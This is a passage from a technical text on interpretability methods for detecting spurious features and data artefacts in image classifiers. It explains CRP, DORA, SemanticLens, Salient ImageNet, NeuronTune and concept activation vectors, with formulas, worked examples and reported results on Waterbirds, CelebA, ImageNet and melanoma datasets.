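Even a well-chosen reference image contains many things besides the one that the neuron responds to. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), also from Achtibat and colleagues, produces a heatmap for one neuron at a time. It works like ordinary relevance propagation, except that at the chosen layer the analyst sets the relevance of every other neuron to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

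$$R_{i\leftarrow k}(x\mid\theta) = \delta_k\,R_k(x\mid\theta)\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The set $\theta$ contains the class and neurons the analyst wants to examine, and $\delta_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is one of them and 0 otherwise. In layers where the analyst has chosen no neurons, $\delta_k$ is always 1.

In the worked example for relevance propagation, neurons P and Q had relevances of 4 and 1. If the analyst selects only P, neuron A receives 3, B receives 1 and C receives 0. These add up to 4, P's relevance, so the heatmap also shows how much P contributed to the prediction. To rank neurons by how much they contributed through a suspicious patch of the image, the analyst can add up each neuron's relevance within that patch alone.

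To test whether this helps people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected the prediction. They showed each type of explanation to a separate group of 25 people recruited online.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
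| CRP heatmaps with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from a late layer | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People using CRP did best, but they still blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. The group using integrated gradients did little better than guessing and reported the highest confidence. All the participants knew which artefact to look for, so the results don't show that CRP would help someone find an unknown one, which was the harder task in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

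### A watermark shared by several classes

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to trace a watermark in ImageNet. They began with one picture of a safe. A VGG16 network's heatmap for this picture highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. They ranked the filters in a late layer by their relevance within that band. The top filters seemed to respond to white strokes, based on the images that activated them most. The images where these filters were most relevant were more specific and showed written characters.

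The group then set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters had helped the network predict "safe", but it could still classify the picture correctly using other features. This result comes from one picture, and the group reports another example where the network depended strongly on such an artefact. Other filters may also have encoded the watermark, since the group only removed those that ranked highest.

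The group then searched in the other direction, starting from one of these filters, number 361, and looking for other classes in which it was highly relevant. These included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and many of the pictures had similar watermarks. The watermark text is thin and pale, which probably explains why nobody removed these pictures from the dataset. A method that examines one class at a time, as SpRAy does, could find the watermark in each class without revealing that the same filter detects it in all of them.

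The same filter also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are valid evidence for those classes. Deleting the filter would remove this evidence too, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes where it detects a watermark.

### Responses below the maximum

Both kinds of maximisation show only the top of a ranking, and an artefact may be easier to notice further down. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, tested this with pictures of white squares, ovals and hearts. They arranged the training set so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, about 60% of the images followed this pattern.

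They then sorted test images by the output of the neuron for "square". The top six were all large squares, and nothing suggested that position mattered. The effect of position was clearer in six images with outputs close to zero. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The neuron scored shapes on the left too high and squares elsewhere too low. Presumably size and shape dominate at the top of the ranking, and position makes a visible difference only when the other evidence is weak.

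The same approach worked on photographs. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where blond hair correlates with being a woman, O'Mahony and colleagues took the images with outputs near zero and grouped them by their activations in the layer before the output. One of three clusters contained blond people with short hair or a masculine jaw, which suggested that the network was relying on this correlation. They retrained the last layer on a balanced selection of such images, without using gender labels. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of CelebA images rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, but average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

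These experiments used only output neurons, whose intended meaning is known from the class label. Zero is also a natural midpoint for a class score, whereas many hidden neurons output zero when their concept is absent. The method is therefore untested on the hidden neurons that a search for artefacts would mostly cover, although looking at images from several parts of a neuron's range takes little effort.

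### Generated images and their reliability

Real images can't reveal an artefact that they don't contain. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and whose training data are not public. The neuron responds to Star Wars, but ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet images that activate it most suggest some other concept. Someone who audits a medical model with images from a different hospital could misread a neuron for the same reason.

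Feature visualisation generates an image without using a dataset. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the neuron's activation. For the CLIP neuron, the resulting image was recognisably related to Star Wars.

However, generated images may not show how a neuron behaves on real ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) calls a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's visualisation without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test data. The paper shows that a person with access to a model can do this, and can make the visualisations show arbitrary pictures such as the Mona Lisa, with little effect on the model's ImageNet accuracy. An auditor who relies on visualisations from a supplier's model could therefore miss an artefact that the supplier wants to hide.

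Deliberate manipulation is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked ordinary networks. If a generated picture of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats. They compared the two layer by layer, taking the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the upper limit for a visualisation. They found that generated images mostly take a different path through the network.

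They also proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network, which is rarely true of a network that needs explaining. They still consider it useful for exploration. If a neuron's visualisation looks like ruler markings, that is a reason to test the neuron on real images with and without rulers.

### Flagging outliers with DORA

Looking at reference images for thousands of neurons is tedious, so Bykov and colleagues search for neurons that differ from the rest of their layer. Most neurons in the late layers of an ImageNet network should encode animals, objects and their parts. A detector for Chinese characters should stand out, because the task has no class for text.

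The DORA method measures how different two neurons are by how each responds to the inputs that most activate the other. To find these inputs in real data, the analyst splits a dataset into $n$ blocks and takes from each block the image that most activates neuron $i$. Using several blocks avoids relying on a single odd image, such as the one from the class "dogsled" that most activates one network's output for "Siberian husky".

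Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the preferred images of neuron $i$. Each pair of neurons then has two vectors, one for each set of images, and the distance depends on the angle between them:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j),\qquad r_{ji} = (\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j)$$

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to rulers. Each has an average activation of 4 on its own preferred images and 3 on the other's. Their vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4). The cosine between them is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. If neither neuron responded to the other's images, the vectors would be (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the distance would be 0.71. A second version of the measure compares the average responses of the whole layer instead of those of the two neurons.

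A small distance between two neurons can also reveal an artefact when the neurons should have nothing in common. In ResNet18, a small image network, the output neurons for "broom" and "safe" were unexpectedly close, and the images that activated both had watermarks.

DORA itself replaces the preferred images with generated ones, so it works without any data. Relying on generated images makes it vulnerable to the problems that Geirhos and colleagues found. Bykov and colleagues report that the angles are mostly the same with real or generated images, but that distances from real images agreed better with human categories. Across eight ImageNet networks, the layer-wide measure had an average correlation with distances based on word meanings of 0.50 with real images and 0.40 with generated ones.

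To test whether the distances reveal unusual neurons, the group trained one network on both small photographs and handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit outputs from all 210 using only the distances. Averaged over five methods for detecting outliers, the pairwise measure had an AUC of 0.90 with real images and 0.89 with generated ones, compared with 0.80 for ordinary correlation. Results varied a lot between outlier methods, though. On real images, the layer-wide measure had a perfect AUC with two methods but only 0.67 with another. White digits on black are also much easier to tell apart from photographs than a ruler is from a lesion.

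The group then applied DORA to published networks. They used the local outlier factor, which flags a point if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its neighbours, and set it to flag about 1% of the neurons in each layer. The images generated for one flagged neuron in ResNet18, number 154, resembled Chinese characters, so the group tested it by pasting random characters into ordinary pictures. The neuron's activation separated the altered pictures from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer, and its nearest neighbours were also sensitive to the characters. The network predicted "carton", among other classes, for the images generated for these neurons, which fits the discovery by Anders and colleagues of Chinese characters on pictures of cartons.

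In MobileNetV2, another small image network, four of the 13 flagged neurons showed similar patterns. In DenseNet121, flagging 1% of the layer found a Chinese character detector but missed neuron 427, which detects Latin text. The group found it only after raising the limit to 3.5%, or 35 neurons. After they retrained all of this network's weights on chest X-rays, the neuron's AUC for detecting Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. This matters in medicine because developers often start from an ImageNet network, and medical images may contain hospital tags or other text. The AUC shows that the retrained network still encodes text, but not that its diagnoses depend on it.

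Unusual neurons don't always detect artefacts. In the CLIP model, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the other five flagged neurons seemed to encode rare but natural concepts. DORA can also miss an artefact that affects many neurons, because those neurons no longer stand out. If a neuron encodes several concepts, averaging over the images that activate it most blurs them together, and DORA ignores weaker responses.

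### Grouping neurons by their relevance

Pahde and colleagues compare neurons by how the network uses them. For each neuron $j$, the analyst collects a vector $r_j$ of its relevance scores on many images, then computes the cosine distance between every pair of neurons:

$$D_{jk} = 1 - \frac{r_j\cdot r_k}{\lVert r_j\rVert\,\lVert r_k\rVert}$$

Suppose one neuron has relevances of 3, 0, 2 and 0 on four images and another has 6, 0, 4 and 0. The distance between them is 0, because the network uses them on the same images and in the same proportions. A neuron with relevances of 0, 2, 0 and 3 is at a distance of 1 from both. The analyst plots all the neurons on a two-dimensional map and looks for groups that lie apart from the rest. The approach assumes the network is large enough to have redundant neurons, so that several encode the artefact and form a visible group.

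The group tried both approaches on the ResNet50 melanoma detector that they had used to test SpRAy. Both isolated neurons for rulers. DORA's distances also isolated neurons for white hair, and the relevance patterns isolated neurons for a bluish tint. The methods therefore complement each other, though the comparison covers one layer and one class, and people interpreted the maps by eye. An expert would still need to judge whether the tint is an artefact. A blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma, but a blue cast over the whole photograph more likely comes from the camera or the lighting.

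The brightness artefact in chest X-rays was harder to find. SpRAy had detected it easily, but Pahde and colleagues could not see it clearly on the map of neurons. A person looking at a neuron's reference images may not notice that the X-rays are all slightly bright.

### Searching neurons by meaning

Outlier methods leave a person to work out what each flagged neuron encodes. Automatic labelling does some of this work. An early method, Network Dissection, compares the places where a neuron is active with hand-drawn outlines of known concepts, so it needs a large annotated dataset. Newer methods use models trained to connect images with language. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to make every neuron in a network searchable.

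SemanticLens first collects the images that most excite neuron $k$ and uses CRP to crop each one to the part that matters. A model such as CLIP then turns each patch into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k} F(x)$$

$E_k$ is the set of patches and $F$ is the CLIP model. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds, and on ImageNet about 30 patches were enough for a stable result. CLIP places text in the same space as images, so an analyst can type "watermark" and retrieve the neurons whose vectors are closest to the word's vector.

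For an audit, the analyst writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. Each neuron gets a score for each list:

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{v\in V_{\text{spur}}}\big\{s(v,\vartheta_k) - s(v_0,\vartheta_k)\big\}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity and $v_0$ is a null embedding, the vector for an empty text prompt. The subtraction corrects for the similarity that patches can have to any text. The score for valid concepts, $a_k^{\text{valid}}$, has the same form.

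Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.27 to "ruler", 0.21 to "irregular streaks" and 0.23 to the empty prompt. Subtracting the empty-prompt similarity gives a spurious score of 0.04 and a valid score of −0.02, so the audit marks the neuron as spurious. If both scores are negative, the audit marks the neuron as unexpected and someone has to inspect it. The analyst then uses CRP to measure how relevant each neuron is to the class, since a ruler detector is less of a concern if the network doesn't use it.

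Neurons that match none of the expected labels can be the most informative. When Dreyer and colleagues examined how a ResNet50 recognises oxen, they found several such neurons among the relevant ones. The image patches for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which correlate with oxen in ImageNet. A later audit that included "palm tree" and "Indian person" as spurious labels did find matching neurons, which suggests that the original labels were incomplete.

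To test whether these concepts affected predictions, the group generated pictures without oxen. Pictures with only one of the concepts, such as a palm tree, rarely got "ox" scores as high as real pictures of oxen. But the network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of the pictures showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. The group audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers.

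CLIP sometimes has no useful representation of a concept. A neuron that encodes that concept may then be flagged as unexpected or get the nearest wrong label. This is likely with medical artefacts, and for skin images Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

Polysemantic neurons cause a different problem. If half of a neuron's patches show rulers and half show hair, their average lies between the two and may match neither. The group measures polysemanticity by splitting the patches into two clusters and computing one minus the cosine similarity between them, so a high value suggests two meanings. In a study with over 200 participants, this and the group's other interpretability measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. But the polysemanticity measure uses the same top patches as the label, so it can't detect a second meaning that appears only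 at lower activations.

### An audit of a melanoma detector

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG16 network that separates melanoma from other skin images. They took the valid concepts, such as asymmetry, ragged borders and colour, from a checklist that dermatologists use. The spurious concepts included hair, rulers, band-aids, red skin and pen marks.

The audit found neurons of both kinds in the layer before the output. Neuron 403 matched "measurement scale bar", neuron 508 matched a blue band-aid and neuron 272 matched red skin. All three concepts were highly relevant to predictions. Band-aids and red skin counted strongly towards the non-melanoma class, as expected, since many benign ISIC images contain coloured patches. Rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

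The group then removed the 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that they had labelled as spurious, without retraining the network. Separately, they retrained the network after taking out images with artefacts and pasting artefacts at random into the rest. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

However, pasting artefacts into the test images showed that removing the neurons had only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to them. A reddish tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining reduced the sensitivity strongly. The audit had correctly identified neurons that respond to the artefacts, but the artefacts also affected the prediction through other routes. The tint pushed non-melanoma images towards the wrong class, even though the red skin neuron supported the right one, so the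 tint was probably acting through neurons that the audit had not labelled as spurious.

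## Picking out neurons by their effect on errors

As the melanoma audit showed, researchers can correctly identify what a neuron responds to without learning how much the predictions depend on it. Some researchers therefore start from the predictions. They select neurons that contribute heavily to predicting a class, neurons whose removal worsens predictions for a particular group of images, or neurons that are more active when the network is wrong. They interpret these neurons afterwards, if at all.

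### The Waterbirds dataset

Two of the three methods in this section use Waterbirds, a benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the size of each group:

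| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Waterbirds tend to appear over water in nature, but this dataset's creators set the strength of the correlation, so the background works as a data artefact. A network that relies on the background does badly on the two mismatched groups, which are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, therefore roughly measures that reliance.

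### Judging the neurons that contribute most

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for spurious features in ImageNet. They used a robust ResNet50, a network whose training included images altered to fool it, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. The last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so they scored neuron $j$ for class $i$ by its average contribution:

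$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's mean activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight on the class score. A neuron with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 scores 1, while a more active neuron with a mean of 5 and a weight of 0.1 scores only 0.5.

The top five neurons for each of 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps, and copies of those images altered to activate it more strongly. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose the main object, the neuron counted as core for that class, and otherwise as spurious.

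The workers labelled 1,000 pairs as core and 160 as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than at the top, so examining only five per class probably misses some. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, across 357 classes.

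To test whether ordinary networks use these features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that most activated each neuron and added noise where the neuron was active. A standard ResNet50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop for some spurious feature was at least 20% higher than for some core feature.

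These results show which parts of the image the standard network relies on, but not which of its neurons are responsible, because the labelled neurons belong to the robust network. "Spurious" is also broader than "artefact" here, because it includes real associations, such as ducks with water. The method needs human judges who can recognise the feature in a picture, and for skin lesions they would also need medical training. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss features with no location in the image, such as gender.

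### Removing channels and watching each group

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removed channels from a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds and measured how each group's training accuracy changed. It chose the channels in two ways. The first took the channels with the largest gradients, which measure how steeply a group's loss changes with each channel's weights. The second took the channels with the largest weights, so the channels were the same for every group.

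Removing one to three channels changed accuracy by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups and 11.96 points in the minority groups. The 11.96-point change came from removing only two channels. A few channels can therefore noticeably affect a minority group, although this change amounts to just 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

The effect also appeared on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces whose smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 training images. Removing one channel changed accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men and by at most 4.85 points for the other groups. Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

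The direction of the change suggests that these channels do not encode the background. If a channel linked water to waterbirds, removing it should improve accuracy on landbirds on water. You et al. also gave the selected channels random weights, and accuracy on both minority groups fell. The channels seem to help the network classify exceptions to the shortcut. They could do this by encoding valid features of the birds or by storing details of particular training images.

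Test images can help separate these explanations, since a valid feature should also help with new images. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after removing the channels with the largest weights.

| Channels removed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
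| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The results for waterbirds on land fit memorisation well. Removing three channels changed training accuracy by 10.72 points, which is only six images, and hardly changed test accuracy. The evidence is weaker for landbirds on water, where removing three channels changed test accuracy more than training accuracy. The original network also classified only 47.83% of this group's training images correctly, so it can't have memorised most of them.

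A channel that stores exceptions can still help keep a shortcut in place. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks often learn a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorise the rest. Once the training loss reaches zero, training provides no signal for learning a better rule. But deleting the channel afterwards would remove the memorised exceptions and leave the shortcut.

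You et al. tried to discourage this memorisation during training. They repeatedly made a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of channels, and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. This supports their explanation, but the training changed the whole network and used a different loss function, so the selected channels may not account for all of the improvement. The result also depended on the number of epochs, as worst-group accuracy fell from 64.0% to 55.0% with 10 epochs of this training instead of 20.

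Measuring accuracy per group requires group labels, so this procedure suits an artefact that researchers already suspect. The corrective training can choose channels without group labels, but You and colleagues still selected the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images.

### Comparing right and wrong predictions

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, select neurons without human judges or group labels. They run the network on held-out images and, for each class $y$ and each neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, compare the neuron's activations on wrong and correct predictions:

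$$\delta_i^y = \text{Med}(\text{activations on wrong predictions}) - \text{Med}(\text{activations on correct predictions})$$

Both medians cover only images whose true class is $y$. The method flags the neuron if $\delta_i^y$ is above zero. The example below uses invented activations for eight images of landbirds. The network classifies five correctly and mistakes three for waterbirds.

| Neuron | Correct predictions | Median | Wrong predictions | Median | $\delta$ |
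|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 5, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | −3 |

The method flags neuron A and keeps neuron B. If A responds to water, the value of 6 among its correct predictions could come from an image of a landbird on a lake that the network still recognised. Using the median limits the influence of this one image.

The method then combines the flagged neurons from all classes into one list, sets their activations to zero and retrains the last layer with equal numbers of images from each class. It repeats these steps and keeps the version with the largest total of $|\delta_i^y|$ over all neurons and classes, so choosing the final model doesn't require group labels either.

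Only partly reducing the flagged activations doesn't work. On CelebA, removing them completely gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, keeping 20% of each gave 71.5%, and removing nothing gave 73.0%. The retrained layer can presumably compensate for weaker activations with larger weights.

### The linear model behind the rule

Zheng and colleagues justify the rule with a simplified model in which each input has a core part and a spurious part:

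$$y = \beta^T x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}},\qquad x_{\text{spu}} = (2a-1)\,\gamma y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The variable $a$ is 1 with probability $p$, when the background matches the bird, and 0 otherwise. The vectors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have length 1, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise, with much more noise in the core part than in the spurious part. A linear network trained on such data puts a weight of $z$ on the spurious part and $1-z$ on the core part:

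$$z = \frac{2p-1}{1+r}$$

Here $r$ is the noise variance of the spurious part divided by that of the core part. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.1$, $z$ is about 0.82, so the network relies mostly on the background. If backgrounds matched only half the time, $z$ would be zero.

In this model, most correct predictions come from matched images and most wrong ones from mismatched images. The core part of a neuron's activation is about the same in both cases, but the spurious part changes sign. For the class with label $+\mu$, this gives

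$$\delta_i^y \approx -2\mu\,\gamma^T w_{\text{spu},i}$$

where $w_{\text{spu},i}$ contains the neuron's weights on the spurious part. The difference between the medians therefore isolates the neuron's response to the artefact.

However, the proof covers only the positive class. For the negative class the sign reverses, so a combined list would contain every neuron with any response to the artefact. Zheng and colleagues also assume that each neuron responds about equally to the core and spurious parts, so the model contains no dedicated artefact neurons.

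They prove only that retraining raises the core weight and leaves the spurious weight unchanged. In the example, the core weight rises from 0.18 to about 0.82, and the spurious weight stays at 0.82. On a mismatched image the two parts now cancel out on average, so the network goes from usually being wrong to performing at chance. NeuronTune does much better in practice, so the linear model can't fully explain why it works.

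### NeuronTune's results

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, negation correlates with whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels for validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
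|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| BAM | No | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 |
| NeuronTune | No | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| NeuronTune, retrained on validation images | No | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SELF | Yes | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| DFR | Yes | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

BAM and JTT (from *Just Train Twice*) give extra weight to training examples that an earlier model gets wrong. SELF and DFR retrain only the last layer, on selected or balanced examples. The second NeuronTune version uses half of the validation set to find neurons and the other half to retrain.

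NeuronTune did better than BAM on all four datasets and was competitive with methods that use group labels. Its average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.0% on CelebA.

Some of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer on balanced classes. Without removing any neurons, this step raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 82.7%, about half of the total gain. On CivilComments, accuracy reached 81.5%, nearly matching the full method. On CelebA, it reached only 53.9%, so removing neurons accounted for most of the gain there.

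The method also needs enough errors on examples that the network has not seen. When Zheng and colleagues selected neurons using the training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 78.0%. On MultiNLI it was 42.0%, far worse than with standard training. They suggest that the network had memorised patterns in the training data, so its remaining errors there may reveal little about the shortcut.

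Waterbirds makes this requirement unusually easy to meet. Its creators balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, so half of the landbirds there are on water, compared with 5% in the training set. NeuronTune doesn't use group labels, but on this dataset it benefits from validation images arranged with the artefact in mind. The result on CelebA is more convincing, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men.

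### Valid features that rise with errors

A neuron can be more active on errors without encoding an artefact. When the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, any neuron that supports the "waterbird" prediction is likely to be active, whether it responds to lakes or to long beaks. Kingfishers have long beaks but are labelled as landbirds in this dataset. If the three errors in the invented example were kingfishers in a forest, neuron A could be a beak detector with the same activations. The rule would still flag it, although beak shape is valid evidence.

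In Waterbirds, the background probably causes most of the errors, so the method is less likely to flag a neuron for a useful feature by mistake. In a melanoma detector, harmless moles with irregular borders may be a common source of false alarms. A neuron for irregular borders would then be more active on misclassified benign images than on correctly classified ones, and removing it would make real melanomas harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a flagged neuron usually represents a mixture of core and spurious features, so a researcher looking for an artefact still has to examine the images that activate it.

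Those images also show why the rule has to examine every class. For landbirds, the highest-scoring neurons mostly responded to water. The lowest-scoring neurons, which the method treats as unbiased, responded to features of the birds but also to land backgrounds. Because land helps the network classify most landbirds correctly, the method flags land detectors only through the errors on waterbirds.

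Combining the lists solves this problem for two classes but can cause another when there are more classes. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a well-defined task, a neuron that is biased for one class can't be a core feature of another. Singla and colleagues found a counterexample in ImageNet. One neuron that probably detects mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "valley" and "volcano". If NeuronTune flagged this neuron based on errors on ibexes, it would also remove the neuron for volcanoes. Human judges avoid this problem because they label each class-neuron pair separately.

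### Artefacts that cause no errors

NeuronTune's rule would probably not flag a neuron that detects the band-aids in the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign images had a band-aid, and the network of Nauta and colleagues classified almost all of these correctly, but only about half of the benign images without one. Most of the correctly classified benign images therefore had a band-aid and almost none of the misclassified ones did, so the neuron would have a strongly negative $\delta$ for "benign". No malignant image had a band-aid, so $\delta$ would be about zero for that class, and the rule would keep the neuron as a useful feature.

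An artefact that is present in every image of a class is just as hard to find from errors. *AIM* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. If the held-out images follow the same pattern, a water detector is active on all waterbirds, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, and inactive on all landbirds. Comparing the misclassified and correctly classified images of a class then doesn't reveal the detector, and there are no minority groups on which to measure accuracy.

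An earlier method chose the neurons that carried the most information about whether the network would fail. Singla and Feizi avoided selecting neurons by errors because, they point out, a network can classify every image correctly by using a spurious feature. Ranking neurons by their contribution to a class can still bring such a feature to a judge's attention. Researchers who already suspect a particular artefact can also create the missing combinations themselves, for example by pasting patches onto malignant lesions, and then look for the neurons that respond.

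## Fitting a direction to a known artefact

Researchers who know which artefact they want to find can fit a direction to it instead of searching for a neuron. They use images with and without the artefact to compute a concept activation vector (CAV), which has one weight for each neuron in a layer and points from the activations of images without the artefact towards those of images with it. A CAV can represent an artefact that the network spreads over hundreds of neurons, even if none of them responds only to the artefact.

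### Choosing the layer and the images

The researcher first chooses a layer. Networks tend to encode colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts, such as band-aids, nearer the output. No layer is guaranteed to separate images with the artefact from the rest, so it makes sense to fit a concept activation vector (CAV) at several layers and compare the results on held-out images.

In a convolutional layer, the researcher usually reduces each channel to one number. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues use the channel's maximum value, which ignores the artefact's position. Fitting to the channel's full grid of values would give a separate weight for every position. This could suit an artefact that always appears in the same place, but estimating the extra weights would take more images.

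The images with and without the artefact should come from the same class, because otherwise the CAV can pick up features of the class. A researcher who can insert the artefact, for example by pasting it, can use the same photograph in both groups. Finally, the researcher fits the direction in one of two main ways.

### Classifier CAVs and pattern CAVs

The traditional way is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row of activations per image, and let $t$ contain a label for each image, 1 with the artefact and 0 without. Ridge regression, for example, predicts the labels from the activations:

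$$h^{\text{clf}}:\quad \min_{h,b}\ \lVert t - Ah - b\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Here $b$ is an offset and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The most common choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this is the wrong goal, because the weights that best separate the groups need not point along the change that the artefact causes. They propose the pattern CAV, which reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the labels:

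$$h^{\text{pat}}:\quad \min_{h,b}\ \lVert A - t\,h^\top - b\rVert^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a,t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}$$

Each entry of the direction is the covariance between one neuron's activation $a$ and the label, divided by the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, this is the neuron's mean activation with the artefact minus its mean activation without it.

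An example with two neurons shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to the first neuron and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Skin tone, which has nothing to do with rulers, adds the same random amount to both neurons, with a variance of 1. Each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Within each group, the activations then have the covariance matrix

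$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

A linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the difference between the group means by the inverse of this matrix:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.21}\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier CAV therefore points along (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees from the true direction. The pattern CAV is the difference between the means, (1, 0).

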